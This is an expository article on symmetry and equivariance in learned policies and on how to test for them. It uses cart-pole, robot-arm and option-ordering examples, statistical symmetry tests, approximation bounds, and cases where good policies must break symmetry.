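# Symmetry and Equivariance in Learned Policies, and How to Test for Them

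## What it means for a policy to respect a symmetry

A policy is a rule that takes what an agent observes and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. In current systems the rule is usually a trained neural network, which might set the motor commands of a walking robot or pick one option from a menu. Many of the tasks these networks perform have symmetries. Mirroring the scene in front of a robot also mirrors the correct movement. Reversing the order of a menu changes the position of the best item but not which item is best. A policy respects a symmetry when its actions change to match the change in its input.

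Ordinary training does not guarantee that a policy respects a symmetry. In *Symmetry Considerations for Learning Task Symmetric Robot Policies*, Mittal, Rudin and colleagues (2024) describe a four-legged robot that has to climb onto a box. Its front and back are nearly alike, so a box behind it poses the same problem as a box in front. Trained policies usually master only one of these cases, so the robot may turn round before it climbs, which takes extra time and energy. They add that once such an asymmetry appears, further training tends to magnify it.

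### A pole on a cart

The standard small example is a cart with a hinged pole that the policy has to keep upright. In one common simulation, documented on Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* page, the cart runs on a frictionless track, and the policy pushes it left or right with a fixed force at every step. The policy receives four numbers: the cart's position, the cart's velocity, the pole's angle from the vertical and the pole's angular velocity. Each step earns a reward of 1. The run ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart is more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps.

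Researchers write such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states *s*, a set of actions *a*, a reward function R(s, a), and a transition function T(s′|s, a), which gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action *a* in state *s*. It also has a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A stochastic policy π gives each action *a* a probability π(a|s) in state *s*. A deterministic policy always takes the same action, written π(s), in state *s*. The value function V(s) is the expected total discounted reward from following a policy from state *s* onwards. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state.

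### Groups, orbits and what they act on

Reflecting the cart and pole in a vertical line through the centre of the track changes the sign of all four state numbers. A cart to the right of centre is now to the left of it, a pole that leans right now leans left, and both velocities reverse. The two actions also swap, because a push to the right becomes a push to the left. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues, 2020) uses this pair of rules, one for states and one for actions, to build networks that respect this symmetry by construction.

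Cart-pole is unusually easy to reflect because every number in its state changes sign. *Reflex* (Zhen, Zhang et al., 2026) sorts the quantities found in robot states by how they reflect. For a mirror perpendicular to the unit vector u, the matrix R = I − 2uuᵀ reflects ordinary vectors such as velocities and forces. Angular velocity needs −R instead, because its vector points along the axis of the spin. The falling pole's axis is parallel to the mirror, so R alone would leave the vector unchanged, and the extra minus sign turns a clockwise fall into an anticlockwise one. Time and temperature do not change. If the robot has left and right legs, the transformation must also swap the readings of the two sides. A test script that negates the whole state vector therefore works for cart-pole but fails for a robot whose state includes a clock reading.

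Mirroring twice restores the original, so the mirror and "do nothing" form a group. A group is a set of transformations that includes "do nothing", the combined effect of any two members applied in a row, and a transformation that undoes each member. The symmetries of a square form a group of eight: four rotations (counting the rotation by zero) and four reflections. Mondal, Nair and Siddiqi (2020) illustrate this group in *Group Equivariant Deep Reinforcement Learning* with the video game Snake, where a snake on a square screen moves up, down, left or right to reach food. They draw one game position in all eight versions, with an arrow for the best move, and the arrow turns and flips along with the screen.

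A group *acts* on a set when each transformation g sends every element x to an element gx, such that the "do nothing" transformation leaves x unchanged and applying h and then g gives the same result as applying the combined transformation gh. The same group can act on several sets, in a different way on each. In cart-pole, the mirror transformation changes the signs of the state variables and swaps the two actions. Van der Pol and colleagues write L for the operation on states and K for the one on actions. Most papers write gs and ga, although g stands for a different computation in each. A test implements the two operations separately, and an error in either produces false violations.

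The orbit of a state is the set of all versions of it that the group produces. In cart-pole, every orbit has two members, a state and its mirror image, except when the pole is still and upright at the centre, because that state is its own mirror image. A Snake screen has up to eight versions. A list of three options has 6 orderings, and a list of ten has 3,628,800. The rotations of a tabletop form a continuous group with infinitely many members, which researchers often replace with a few evenly spaced angles.

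### Invariance and equivariance

A function f is invariant if transforming its input leaves the output unchanged:

f(gx) = f(x).

It is equivariant if transforming its input transforms the output in the matching way:

f(gx) = g f(x).

Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which the group does nothing to outputs. Cart-pole contains both. The pole should stay up for as long from a mirrored state as from the original, so the value function ought to be invariant. Cioba, Kayal and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Using Known Invariances*, show that this holds for every equivariant policy in a symmetric task of fixed length, and not just for optimal ones. The push, on the other hand, has to change sides. For a deterministic policy the requirement is

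π(gs) = gπ(s),

and for a stochastic policy it is

π(ga|gs) = π(a|s).

In words, the transformed action must have the same probability in the transformed state as the original action had in the original state. Take a cart on the right half of the track with its pole falling to the right, and a policy that pushes right with probability 0.80:

| | State s | Mirrored state gs |
|---|---|---|
| Cart position | 0.50 | −0.50 |
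| Cart velocity | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Pole angle (radians) | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Pole angular velocity | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Probability of "push right" | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Probability of "push left" | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The formula determines the last two entries on the right. If *a* is "push right", then ga is "push left", so "push left" must have probability 0.80 in the mirrored state, leaving 0.20 for "push right". A policy that pushed right with probability 0.80 in both states would be invariant, which is a fault here because it would usually push the second cart out from under its pole.

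When the policy chooses from a short list of actions, the symmetry must permute the action probabilities, here from (0.20, 0.80) to (0.80, 0.20). Many robot policies instead output the mean and covariance matrix of a Gaussian over continuous actions. The mean must transform like an action, and the covariance Σ must become gΣgᵀ, as Zhen and colleagues work out.

Notation varies between papers. Cioba and colleagues, for example, write the condition with the inverse transformation, g⁻¹, on the right-hand side. This makes no difference for a mirror, which is its own inverse. But for a quarter turn, a tester who combines a formula from one paper with rotation code from another may compare the policy's action with one turned the wrong way.

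A policy can also be equivariant and still perform badly. A policy that chooses left or right with equal probability in every state satisfies the cart-pole condition exactly. So does one that always pushes the cart in the direction opposite to the pole's lean, though it drops the pole almost at once.

### Different outputs transform differently

Other tasks need a different rule for actions than the cart-pole's plain swap. *On-Robot Learning With Equivariant Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot arm that works over a table and receives an image taken from straight above. Each action has five components: the gripper's movement in the two horizontal directions x and y, its movement up or down, its turn about the vertical axis, and how far its fingers open. If the image turns by 90 degrees, the (x, y) part must turn with it and the other three components must stay the same.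 For example, if the policy moves the gripper by (0.03, 0.01) metres for the original image, it should move it by (−0.01, 0.03) metres when the image is turned a quarter turn anticlockwise.

The twist stays the same because it is measured relative to the gripper's current direction, so a turn of ten degrees anticlockwise is the same from any side of the table. If the policy output a compass direction instead, that number would have to shift by 90 degrees. If the transformation were a reflection rather than a rotation, the twist would change sign, for the same reason that the pole's angular velocity does. The right rule for an action therefore depends on both the group and how the designers encoded the action.

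Symmetry can also apply to options in a list, which have no geometry. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026), a benchmark for models that return probabilities over a given set of answers, has a model decide which team should handle a customer's request: billing, engineering or retention. The test then lists the teams in reverse order under neutral names, so retention becomes x, engineering becomes y and billing becomes z. The probability of each new name must equal the probability of the team it stands for. In Feng's worked example, the model first gives billing, engineering and retention probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, then gives z, y and x probabilities of 0.62, 0.24 and 0.14. Billing's probability fell by 0.08 even though only the names and order changed.

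A tester has to match options by content, not position, as *Evaluating Latent Knowledge Stability in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) also stresses for multiple-choice questions with permuted answers. A tester who compared the first option in each ordering would compare 0.70 for billing with 0.14 for retention and report a gap of 0.56, even though the model had barely changed. The chosen team should stay the same, so its label should change. The property can be called invariance if one describes the team, or equivariance if one describes the label.

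Some current models fail this kind of test. In *LightDecision-1*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) rotated the order of the options in 48 questions about images, which gave 144 comparisons per model. Intern-Decision-4B switched to a different option in 22 of them, and the probability it gave a single option changed by as much as 0.63. The researchers' own model, whose final layers treat the options as an unordered set, never switched, and its probabilities changed by less than 0.0000002, which is rounding error.

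### Task, observation channel and policy

So far, the policy's input has been the state itself. In practice, a camera or other sensor produces that input from the state. The task, this observation channel and the policy can each be symmetric or not.

A task is symmetric if transforming both the state and the action leaves the reward unchanged and transforms the next state in the same way. In Gymnasium's cart-pole, the reward, the limits and the range of starting positions are the same on the left and right. A sloping track would break the task's symmetry, regardless of the policy.

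The observation channel is symmetric if transforming the world transforms the sensor's output in the way the tester assumes. *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Nguyen, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) makes this a separate condition in its definition of a symmetric task with incomplete information, alongside conditions on rewards, transitions and starting situations. A camera that views a table at a slant violates this condition. When the objects on the table are turned by 90 degrees, the new picture is not the old picture turned by 90 degrees, because near things still look large and far things small. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (Wang, Park and colleagues, 2022) calls turning the objects the object transform and turning the picture the image transform. With a slanted camera, rotating a stored picture produces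 an image that no arrangement of the table would give, so a policy's reaction to it is poor evidence of how the policy behaves in use. The robot of Wang, Jia and colleagues had two slanted depth cameras, and software merged their data into a single view from straight above, in which the two transforms agree.

In cart-pole, a bad sensor can be mistaken for a bad policy. Suppose the angle sensor reads one degree too far to the right. A pole leaning two degrees right gives a reading of 3, but its mirror image gives −1 instead of −3. A policy that is equivariant in its readings may then choose actions that aren't mirror images. It will pass a test that negates the readings but may fail one that mirrors the physical cart and pole. Both results are correct, because the first test checks only the policy and the second checks the policy and sensor together.

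A policy with memory takes the whole history of observations and actions as input, so the symmetry must also be defined for histories. Nguyen and colleagues transform a history by transforming every past observation and action in it. Mirroring only the latest frame would give the policy a history that could not have happened.

A policy can respect a symmetry without producing movement that looks symmetric. Mittal and colleagues distinguish symmetry in how a task is done from symmetry in the motion. A robot climbing a tall box may have to use its legs unevenly, but its policy still respects the symmetry if it climbs a box behind it in the corresponding uneven way. *Augmenting learning using symmetry in a biologically-inspired domain* (2019) makes the same point about gaits. When symmetry is defined by mirrored states and actions, a symmetric policy can produce either a walk with alternating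 legs or a gallop with the legs in step. Checking a single run for lopsided movement therefore doesn't test whether the policy respects the symmetry.

### Testing without an answer key

This property appeals to testers because they can check it without knowing the correct output, such as the best push for a given cart or the team that should get the ticket. The tester transforms an input, runs the policy on both versions, and checks whether the outputs match under the rule. Software engineers call such a rule a metamorphic relation and use it to test programs when nobody can supply the correct output.

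*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies the idea to systems that people can no longer grade, such as chess engines. If two positions must have the same true value and the engine gives them different ones, at least one of its evaluations is wrong, though the tester cannot tell which. The inference is less direct for actions, because two actions may be equally good. A symmetric task always has at least one optimal policy that respects the symmetry, but it can also have optimal policies that do not. A mismatch between a policy's outputs therefore proves that the policy is asymmetric, but showing that the asymmetry hurts performance requires a further argument.

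## Checking that the task has the symmetry

If the track under a cart slopes, a policy that treats left and right differently may simply be doing its job. A tester therefore has to check the task before the policy. A task is symmetric under a group if two conditions hold for every transformation g in the group, all states s and s′, and every action *a*:

R(gs, ga) = R(s, a)

P(gs′|gs, ga) = P(s′|s, a)

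These conditions state the earlier definition of a symmetric task in symbols, with P for the transition function called T above. If some actions are illegal in some states, ga must also be legal in gs exactly when *a* is legal in s. For continuous states, the transition condition applies to the probability of landing in a region instead of at a point.

### Why a symmetric task has a symmetric solution

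Zinkevich and Balch (2001), in *Symmetry in Markov Decision Processes and Its Implications*, showed that such a task has a symmetric optimal value function and at least one symmetric optimal policy. The proof follows value iteration, a standard way to compute optimal values. Let Q\*(s, a) be the expected discounted reward from taking action *a* in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Value iteration starts from Q₀ = 0 and repeats the update

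Qₖ₊₁(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) Vₖ(s′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and Vₖ(s′) is the largest value of Qₖ(s′, a′) over actions a′.

1. Q₀ is zero everywhere, so Q₀(gs, ga) = Q₀(s, a).
2. Suppose Qₖ(gs, ga) = Qₖ(s, a) for some k. The transformation g only reshuffles the actions, so the best action in gs is worth as much as the best action in s. Hence Vₖ(gs) = Vₖ(s).
3. Now apply the update to the pair (gs, ga). It gives R(gs, ga) + γ Σ P(gs′|gs, ga) Vₖ(gs′). Summing over gs′ instead of s′ changes only the order of the terms, because g pairs the states off one to one.
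4. The two conditions and step 2 turn this expression into R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) Vₖ(s′), which is Qₖ₊₁(s, a). The property therefore carries over from each round to the next.
5. Every update shrinks the distance between two Q functions by a factor of at least γ, so the rounds converge to Q\*. It follows that Q\*(gs, ga) = Q\*(s, a) and V\*(gs) = V\*(s).

An action *a* is therefore optimal in *s* exactly when *ga* is optimal in *gs*. With finitely many actions, a policy that picks uniformly at random among the optimal actions in each state is both optimal and equivariant. Equivariance sometimes requires this randomness. When the pole stands still and upright at the centre of the track, the two pushes are mirror images of each other, so an equivariant policy must give each a probability of one half.

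*Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Ravindran and Barto, 2001) uses symmetry to shrink the task. An MDP homomorphism maps the state-action pairs of one MDP onto those of a smaller one while preserving rewards and transition probabilities. In cart-pole, it merges every state with its mirror image. *On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes* (Narayanamurthy and Ravindran, 2008) gives the rule for carrying a policy back to the full task: split the probability of each action in the small model equally among the original actions that map to it. An optimal policy of the small model then becomes an optimal, equivariant policy of the full one.

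### Checking with a simulator

If a simulator can start from any state, the tester can check the symmetry directly. The tester sets the simulator to s, applies *a*, and records the reward r and next state s′, then sets it to gs, applies ga, and checks whether the reward is r and the next state is gs′. Suppose a push to the right takes a resting cart to a velocity of 0.195. On a level track, a push to the left takes it to −0.195. If a slope adds 0.01 per step, the two velocities are 0.205 and −0.185. Symmetry would require the second to be −0.205, so the tester measures a gap of 0.02.

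One step per pair is enough, because the conditions concern single steps. Longer runs would only let rounding errors grow. The tester must restore everything that affects the next step, including timers and the memory of low-level controllers. If the simulator is random, the tester compares two distributions, which takes many single steps from each starting pair. If the conditions hold for g and for h, they also hold for one followed by the other, so the tester doesn't need to check the whole group. For a square, checking one quarter turn and one reflection covers all eight symmetries.

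Symmetry can fail for many reasons:

| Feature of the task | What it breaks | Where the break appears |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Rotations about a horizontal axis, but not about the vertical | Transitions |
| A worn motor on one side | The left-right mirror of a robot | Transitions |
| A fixed obstacle | Rotations of the workspace, near the obstacle | Transitions |
| A slanted camera | Rotations of the picture, but not of the objects | Observations |
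| Castling in chess | The left-right mirror of the board, while either side may still castle | Legal moves |
| A rule to drive on the right | The left-right mirror of a road scene | Rewards and other drivers' behaviour |
| A bonus for using the right arm | The left-right mirror of a two-armed robot | Rewards |

Several of these breaks depend on what the designers include in the state. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (Chang, Park et al., 2025) uses a grid world whose state lists only the positions of the agent and its goal. Fixed obstacles break the rotational symmetry, because rotating the agent and the goal leaves the obstacles in place. If the state also listed the obstacles and the rotation moved them too, the symmetry would return.

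The same example shows that the symmetry can break in only some states. An obstacle breaks it only for moves that run into the obstacle, and a joint limit only for postures close to the limit. Randomly drawn states may miss these cases, so a tester should add states near walls, limits and contacts, as well as states from real rollouts.

### Checking with logged data only

Often the tester has no simulator, only a log of states, actions, rewards and next states. They then cannot run the mirrored situation and have to rely on whatever similar situations the log contains. In the statistical tests, X is the input (here the state and action) and Y is the outcome (the reward and next state). The null hypothesis is that the distribution of Y given X is equivariant under a specified group. The same tests apply to a logged policy if X is the observation and Y is the action.

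One method is to transform all the records and check whether the data set as a whole looks the same, but this works only if the logged inputs are symmetrically distributed. If the cart spent most of its time on the right, the mirrored log looks different even when the physics is symmetric. Chiu and Bloem-Reddy (2023) explain this problem in *Non-parametric Hypothesis Tests for Distributional Group Symmetry*.

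Cart-pole gives a simple example of their alternative. The tester mirrors every record of a push to the left, so that all records show a push to the right, and tags the mirrored ones. If the task is symmetric, the outcome for a given state and push doesn't depend on the tag. In general, the tester maps each input to a standard member of its orbit and applies the same transformation to the outcome. Chiu and Bloem-Reddy prove that symmetry holds exactly when, within each orbit, the mapped outcome is independent of where the original input lay.

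General-purpose tests of conditional independence are weak, however. A test that limits false alarms for every possible distribution cannot detect any alternative. Chiu, Sharp and Bloem-Reddy (2024), in *Randomization Tests for Conditional Group Symmetry*, avoid this problem by holding part of the data fixed. In the cart-pole version, the tester keeps the standardised records, redraws their tags from records with similar inputs, and undoes the mirroring according to the new tags. Repeating this B times gives B artificial logs that look like the real one if the task is symmetric. A statistic T measures how far a log lies from a further randomised copy. Chiu and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the average similarity of records within two samples with the average similarity between them. The p-value is

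p = (1 + number of artificial logs with T at least as large as the real log's) / (B + 1).

With B = 100 and a threshold of 0.05, a symmetric task fails the test with probability 5/101, or just under 5%. This guarantee is exact only if the tester draws the tags from their true distribution. If the distribution is estimated, the guarantee holds approximately for large samples.

Chiu and colleagues tried the tests on simulated particle collisions, where physics predicts that the momenta of two particles rotate together. Across 1,000 samples of 100 events each, the randomization tests rejected this symmetry at most 0.5% of the time. Shuffling the second particles between events destroys the symmetry, and the tests then rejected it 89% to 92% of the time. In another experiment, the asymmetry affected only two dimensions of the data, and adding symmetric dimensions made it harder to detect. The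 asymmetry from one worn motor on a robot with dozens of joints would be hard to detect for the same reason.

*Testing for geometric invariance and equivariance* (Christie and Aston, 2022) uses a simpler comparison that needs stronger assumptions. The tester must know how fast the average outcome can change as the input changes, and how often noise alone separates two outcomes by more than some threshold t. The test picks a random record, transforms it, and finds the logged input nearest to the transformed one. It then takes the gap between the two outcomes and subtracts the largest difference that could result from the distance between the two inputs. If the remainder exceeds t more often than noise alone would produce, the test rejects symmetry. For example, if noise exceeds t in at most 5% of comparisons, 12 cases in 100 give a p-value of about 0.004. A second version of the test needs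 less prior knowledge but raises somewhat too many false alarms in samples of 50 or fewer.

A rejection means that the log fits the stated symmetry poorly, but the task may still be symmetric. The tester may have coded the transformation wrongly, or an unrecorded variable may differ between the two sides, for instance if operators ran all the left-hand trials on a fresh battery. All these tests also assume independent records, but successive steps of one run are correlated, so drawing records from different runs is safer. A failure to reject is even weaker evidence, particularly if few logged inputs resemble transformed versions of others.

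The tests also don't locate the asymmetry. To find it, Chang and colleagues train two models to predict the next state from logged data, one equivariant by construction and one unconstrained. The two can agree where the task is symmetric, but near an obstacle that breaks the symmetry, the equivariant model can only predict an average over the rotated versions of the situation. The researchers flag state-action pairs where the models' disagreement is unusually large compared with the other pairs, so the method suits rare breaks and not something like gravity that acts everywhere.

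### When the symmetry is only approximate

With enough data, a test will reject symmetry in almost any real machine, since no two motors are identical. The size of the asymmetry therefore matters more than its existence. Ravindran and Barto's *Approximate Homomorphisms* gave an early framework for such inexact symmetries. Chang and colleagues bound how much a small asymmetry can change the optimal values.

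They compare the real task N with an averaged task E. The reward of E for (s, a) is the mean of the real rewards over all transformed pairs (gs, ga), and its transition probabilities are averaged the same way. This makes E exactly symmetric. Let ε_R be the largest difference in reward between the two tasks, and let ε_P be the largest total variation distance between their next-state distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For a mirror symmetry, each is half the largest gap that the simulator check finds between a pair and its mirror image.

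Write U_N and U_E for the value-iteration update in each task, and suppose that no reward exceeds R_max in size. No value can then exceed V_max = R_max/(1−γ). If both updates start from the same Q, their results differ by at most ε_R from the rewards and 2γV_max ε_P from the transitions. Call the total

δ = ε_R + 2γV_max ε_P.

The optimal functions Q_N and Q_E do not change under their own updates. Writing ‖·‖ for the largest absolute value over all state-action pairs,

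‖Q_N − Q_E‖ ≤ ‖U_N Q_N − U_N Q_E‖ + ‖U_N Q_E − U_E Q_E‖ ≤ γ‖Q_N − Q_E‖ + δ.

Moving the γ term to the left gives the result:

‖Q_N − Q_E‖ ≤ δ/(1−γ).

Take R_max = 1, ε_R = 0.01 and ε_P = 0.001:

| γ | V_max | δ | Bound on the value gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.028 | 0.28 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.208 | 20.8 |

The bound for the same small asymmetry rises from 2.8% of V_max to 20.8%, mostly because of the transition term, which grows with 1/(1−γ)². If rewards cannot be negative, the factor of 2 is unnecessary and the bounds fall to 0.19 and 10.9. To bound the regret of using E's optimal policy in the real task, a tester must double the bound, because the argument applies once to the optimal values and once to that policy's values.

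The bound is also loose because it uses the largest mismatch anywhere in the task. Suppose an obstacle in a grid world blocks one move, while the three rotated versions of that move are free. The averaged task lets the blocked move succeed with probability 0.75, so ε_P = 0.75. With γ = 0.9 and no reward mismatch, the bound is 135, although no two values in such a task can differ by more than 20. So although a small bound is reassuring, a large one is no evidence that enforcing the symmetry would do harm. When the bound is large, experiments are more informative. When Chang and colleagues added obstacles to their grid world, a strictly equivariant learner deteriorated much faster than an unconstrained one. In a simulated swimming task whose symmetry is nearly exact, strictly equivariant learners were among the best.

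### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance

Whether an assumed symmetry does harm depends on which inputs occur. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2023) classifies each pair of an input x and a transformation g. If f(x) is the right output for x, the symmetry is *correct* when gx also occurs and f(gx) = gf(x), *incorrect* when gx occurs but f(gx) ≠ gf(x), and *extrinsic* when gx never occurs. For half-turns of printed digits, the symmetry is correct for 0, incorrect for 6 because it becomes a 9, and extrinsic for 4 because an upside-down 4 is not a digit.

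An incorrect symmetry limits how accurate a model can be. An invariant classifier must give every member of an orbit the same label, so at best it is right only about the members with the most common label. If all ten digits are equally common, a rotation-invariant classifier gets at least half of the 6s and 9s wrong, which is 10% of all the digits. In the experiment by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, an invariant network scored 92.5% and an ordinary one 96.6%. The first score is slightly above the predicted maximum of 90%, probably because in some fonts a rotated 9 differs from a 6.

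For numerical outputs the floor is a variance. Suppose the best steering command is +3 in one state and −1 in its mirror image, where symmetry would require −3. Mapped back to the original frame, the two targets are +3 and +1. If both states are equally common, the best an equivariant policy can do is to output +2 and −2, with a squared error of 1 in each state. The general bound computes this variance for every orbit and averages the results, weighting each orbit by how often it occurs. (This version assumes that transformations do not stretch the outputs.)

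The researchers also trained a simulated robot on a mixture of two tasks. Stacking a triangle on a cube has a mirror symmetry, but pushing a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right does not. If a fraction c of the trials are stacking, a mirror-equivariant policy can succeed in at most 0.5 + 0.5c of all trials. The trained equivariant policy came close to this limit at every mixture, while an ordinary network's success rate hardly changed.

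The extrinsic case has no such floor, but performance can still suffer. In another version of the sorting job, the two sides of the table had different shades of grey, so a mirrored picture never occurred. The equivariant policy could in principle tell left from right by the shades, but it succeeded in only 71.5% of trials, against 99.5% for the ordinary network. The rotated pictures from a slanted camera, described earlier, are also extrinsic cases.

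### Finding symmetries that nobody has specified

Finding all the symmetries of a task from scratch is much harder than checking a candidate group. Narayanamurthy and Ravindran treat a finite MDP as a graph in which states are points and actions are labelled arrows that carry probabilities and rewards. A symmetry is a relabelling that leaves this graph unchanged. They prove that finding these relabellings is as hard, up to a polynomial factor, as deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from the names of their points. Nobody knew a polynomial-time algorithm for that problem when they wrote in 2008, though existing software solved typical cases well. The size of the graph is a bigger obstacle in practice. A task with 20 yes-or-no features has more than a million states, and the method needs exact probabilities for all of them.

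Recent methods search a large candidate group for the symmetries that the data support. *Adaptive Symmetry Discovery for Dynamical System Identification* (2026) describes a procedure that draws transformations at random and keeps those for which some symmetric model reproduces the observed trajectory exactly. If at least one in B of the candidates is a true symmetry, finding N true symmetries takes at most BN draws on average. The number of true symmetries needed to generate the full group of them grows only with the logarithm of that group's size. *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances* (2026) handles noise by fitting a model with and without each candidate symmetry and comparing the two models' errors on fresh data.

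In other cases, such as the slanted camera, the group is known but its effect on the sensors is not. *MIRROR* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) learns from logged robot data how the picture changes when an object such as a drawer turns. Neural networks compress each picture and command into codes on which a rotation acts in a fixed, simple way, then decode the rotated codes. Training pushes the transformed records (picture, command, next picture, reward) to be statistically indistinguishable from real ones. Further penalties make two rotations in a row agree with the combined rotation and stop the system from leaving everything unchanged. On four simulated tasks, robots that used the learned transformations succeeded 85.1% of the time, compared with 80.5% without them.

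A tester should be careful about borrowing such a transformation. MIRROR assumes the symmetry and learns how it looks, so it cannot show that the task is symmetric. Its training goal also requires the logged data to be symmetric, which, as Liu and colleagues point out, depends on how people collected them. The learned rotations are also inexact. The error from applying two in a row was 61% lower than with an earlier method, but still well above zero. If a policy appears to violate a symmetry under a learned transformation, part of the measured error may therefore come from the transformation.

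## When a good policy may break the symmetry

An optimal policy for a symmetric task may break the symmetry, so a test that treats every mismatch as a fault can raise false alarms, even if the tester has checked the task carefully.

### Ties between good actions

Suppose a robot on an open grid has to reach a square three steps up and three steps to the right. Up and right are equally good first moves, because every shortest route contains three of each. In the mirrored state, the goal is up and to the left, so up and left are equally good. A policy that moves right first in the original state must move left first in the mirrored state to preserve the symmetry. If it moves up instead, it breaks the symmetry but can still reach both goals in six moves.

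The two states' optimal actions always mirror each other, but the policy's choices among them may not. Software often makes these choices by accident. Many systems run a trained policy greedily, always taking its most probable action. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) defines the greedy version of a policy so that it splits exact ties evenly, which keeps an equivariant policy equivariant, but notes that exact ties almost never occur in practice. Through rounding alone, a network might give "right" a probability of 0.5000001 in the first grid state and give its mirror image, "left", 0.4999999 in the second. The greedy actions then fail to mirror each other, although the probabilities differ by only 0.0000002.

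### States that are their own mirror image

In a self-symmetric state, equivariance can rule out every good deterministic choice. Let g be a transformation that leaves s unchanged, so gs = s, and let π be a deterministic equivariant policy. Then

π(s) = π(gs) = gπ(s).

The first step holds because s and gs are the same state, and the second follows from the definition of equivariance. So g also leaves the action unchanged. The same is true of every transformation that leaves s unchanged, so the action has at least as much symmetry as the state. Xie and Smidt (2024) state this result for equivariant functions in general in *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets*.

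*SymmPI* (2023) describes how every equivariant function can be built by choosing one member of each orbit, giving it any output that its self-symmetries leave unchanged, and using the symmetries to determine the outputs for the rest of the orbit. A deterministic equivariant policy therefore exists exactly when every self-symmetric state has an action with the required symmetry. Cart-pole fails this condition at the balanced, centred state, because neither push is its own mirror image. Nguyen and colleagues state that every symmetric task with incomplete information has an optimal policy that is both equivariant and deterministic, but cart-pole shows that their theorem also requires each self-symmetric history to have an optimal action that shares its symmetry.

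Suppose a car is driving straight towards a post on a symmetric road. Mirroring the scene leaves it unchanged but turns a steering angle θ into −θ, so a deterministic equivariant policy must choose an angle with θ = −θ. The only such angle is zero, which steers the car into the post. Balachandar, Poulenard and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking the Symmetry*, prove a three-dimensional version of this result. If the input has a mirror plane, the part of the output perpendicular to that plane must equal its own negative, so it is zero. In their experiment, an equivariant network could not divide symmetric models of aeroplanes into left and right halves.

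Suppose swerving to either side carries a penalty of 1 and colliding carries a penalty of 100. A policy that always swerves right by 15 degrees is optimal, while one that steers straight ahead has a regret of 99. A test that mirrors the scene and compares steering angles flags the safe policy, which outputs 15 degrees where symmetry requires −15, and passes the policy that crashes. The problem eases if the car can also brake, because mirroring the scene leaves braking unchanged.

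A camera will rarely see a post exactly ahead, but an equivariant network can also steer too little when the post is slightly off centre. A typical neural network is continuous, so its steering cannot jump from left to right as the post's position changes. Suppose the car must steer at least 15 degrees to miss the post, and the network's output changes by at most 30 degrees per centimetre of sideways movement of the post. An equivariant network outputs zero when the post is at the centre, so it steers too little whenever the post is within half a centimetre of the centre. Letting the output change faster with the post's position narrows this range but cannot eliminate it.

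Equivariance also allows a policy's action to be more symmetric than the state requires. A policy that steers straight ahead in every scene, even when the post is well to one side, is perfectly equivariant. *Reducing Symmetry Increase in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes the symmetry that a network's output must have from the unnecessary symmetry it gains.

### Choosing at random and remembering the choice

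In a section of *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023), Lawrence, Xie and Smidt describe two ways to view a symmetric input whose desired output is less symmetric. The input may lack information. For example, the road may slope to the left, making one swerve better, and the remedy is to add the slope to the input. Alternatively, all the less symmetric outputs may be equally valid, which physicists call spontaneous symmetry breaking. For example, when a piece of iron cools without an external magnetic field, each small region becomes magnetised in a random direction.

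When both swerves are valid, a policy can choose each with probability one half, as with the balanced cart-pole, and either choice avoids the post. To do this, it must be able to output a distribution with two peaks. A symmetric policy that outputs a Gaussian over steering angles must centre it on zero. With a standard deviation of 10 degrees, about 87% of its choices fall within 15 degrees of straight ahead and hit the post.

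Xie and Smidt get the same effect by feeding an equivariant network an extra random input. In the car's case, the input could be +1 or −1, and mirroring flips its sign. Each value produces one swerve, and the two swerves together form a symmetric set. A tester who mirrors the scene but forgets to flip the extra input will get a false violation.

A random choice at every step can make the car turn left and then right. Suppose the car responds slowly, so the scene still looks symmetric for four steps. Four independent coin tosses all agree only one time in eight. A policy with memory needs to toss the coin only once. After it chooses left, its history is no longer symmetric, because it contains "left" and its mirror image contains "right". From then on, the rule "continue as you began" is both deterministic and equivariant.

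The robot tasks of Nguyen and colleagues depend on this kind of memory. In one, an arm sees two identical blocks, only one of which it can move. It has to try one and, if it is stuck, remember the failure and go to the other. If the blocks lie on opposite sides of the gripper, a half turn leaves the first image unchanged, so nothing in it favours either block. The researchers transferred trained policies for four such tasks to a real arm and tested each in 50 runs, half of which began with the immovable object. Success rates ranged from 80% to 92%.

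A tester who transforms a history must therefore also transform the choice the policy has already made. Nguyen and colleagues set the memory's starting contents to zero, which is symmetric, but contents left over from an earlier run could bias the first choice toward one side. To tell whether the first choice was random or fixed, the tester needs the policy's probabilities or many repeated runs.

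### Partners who have never met

An agent acting alone can break a tie either way, but two agents may have to break it the same way. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that can avoid a collision by swerving left or right, or by slowing down. In self-play, the usual training method, the robots learn together as one team, and each team settles on a side at random. Each team then works well on its own, but robots from separately trained teams crash half the time when paired.

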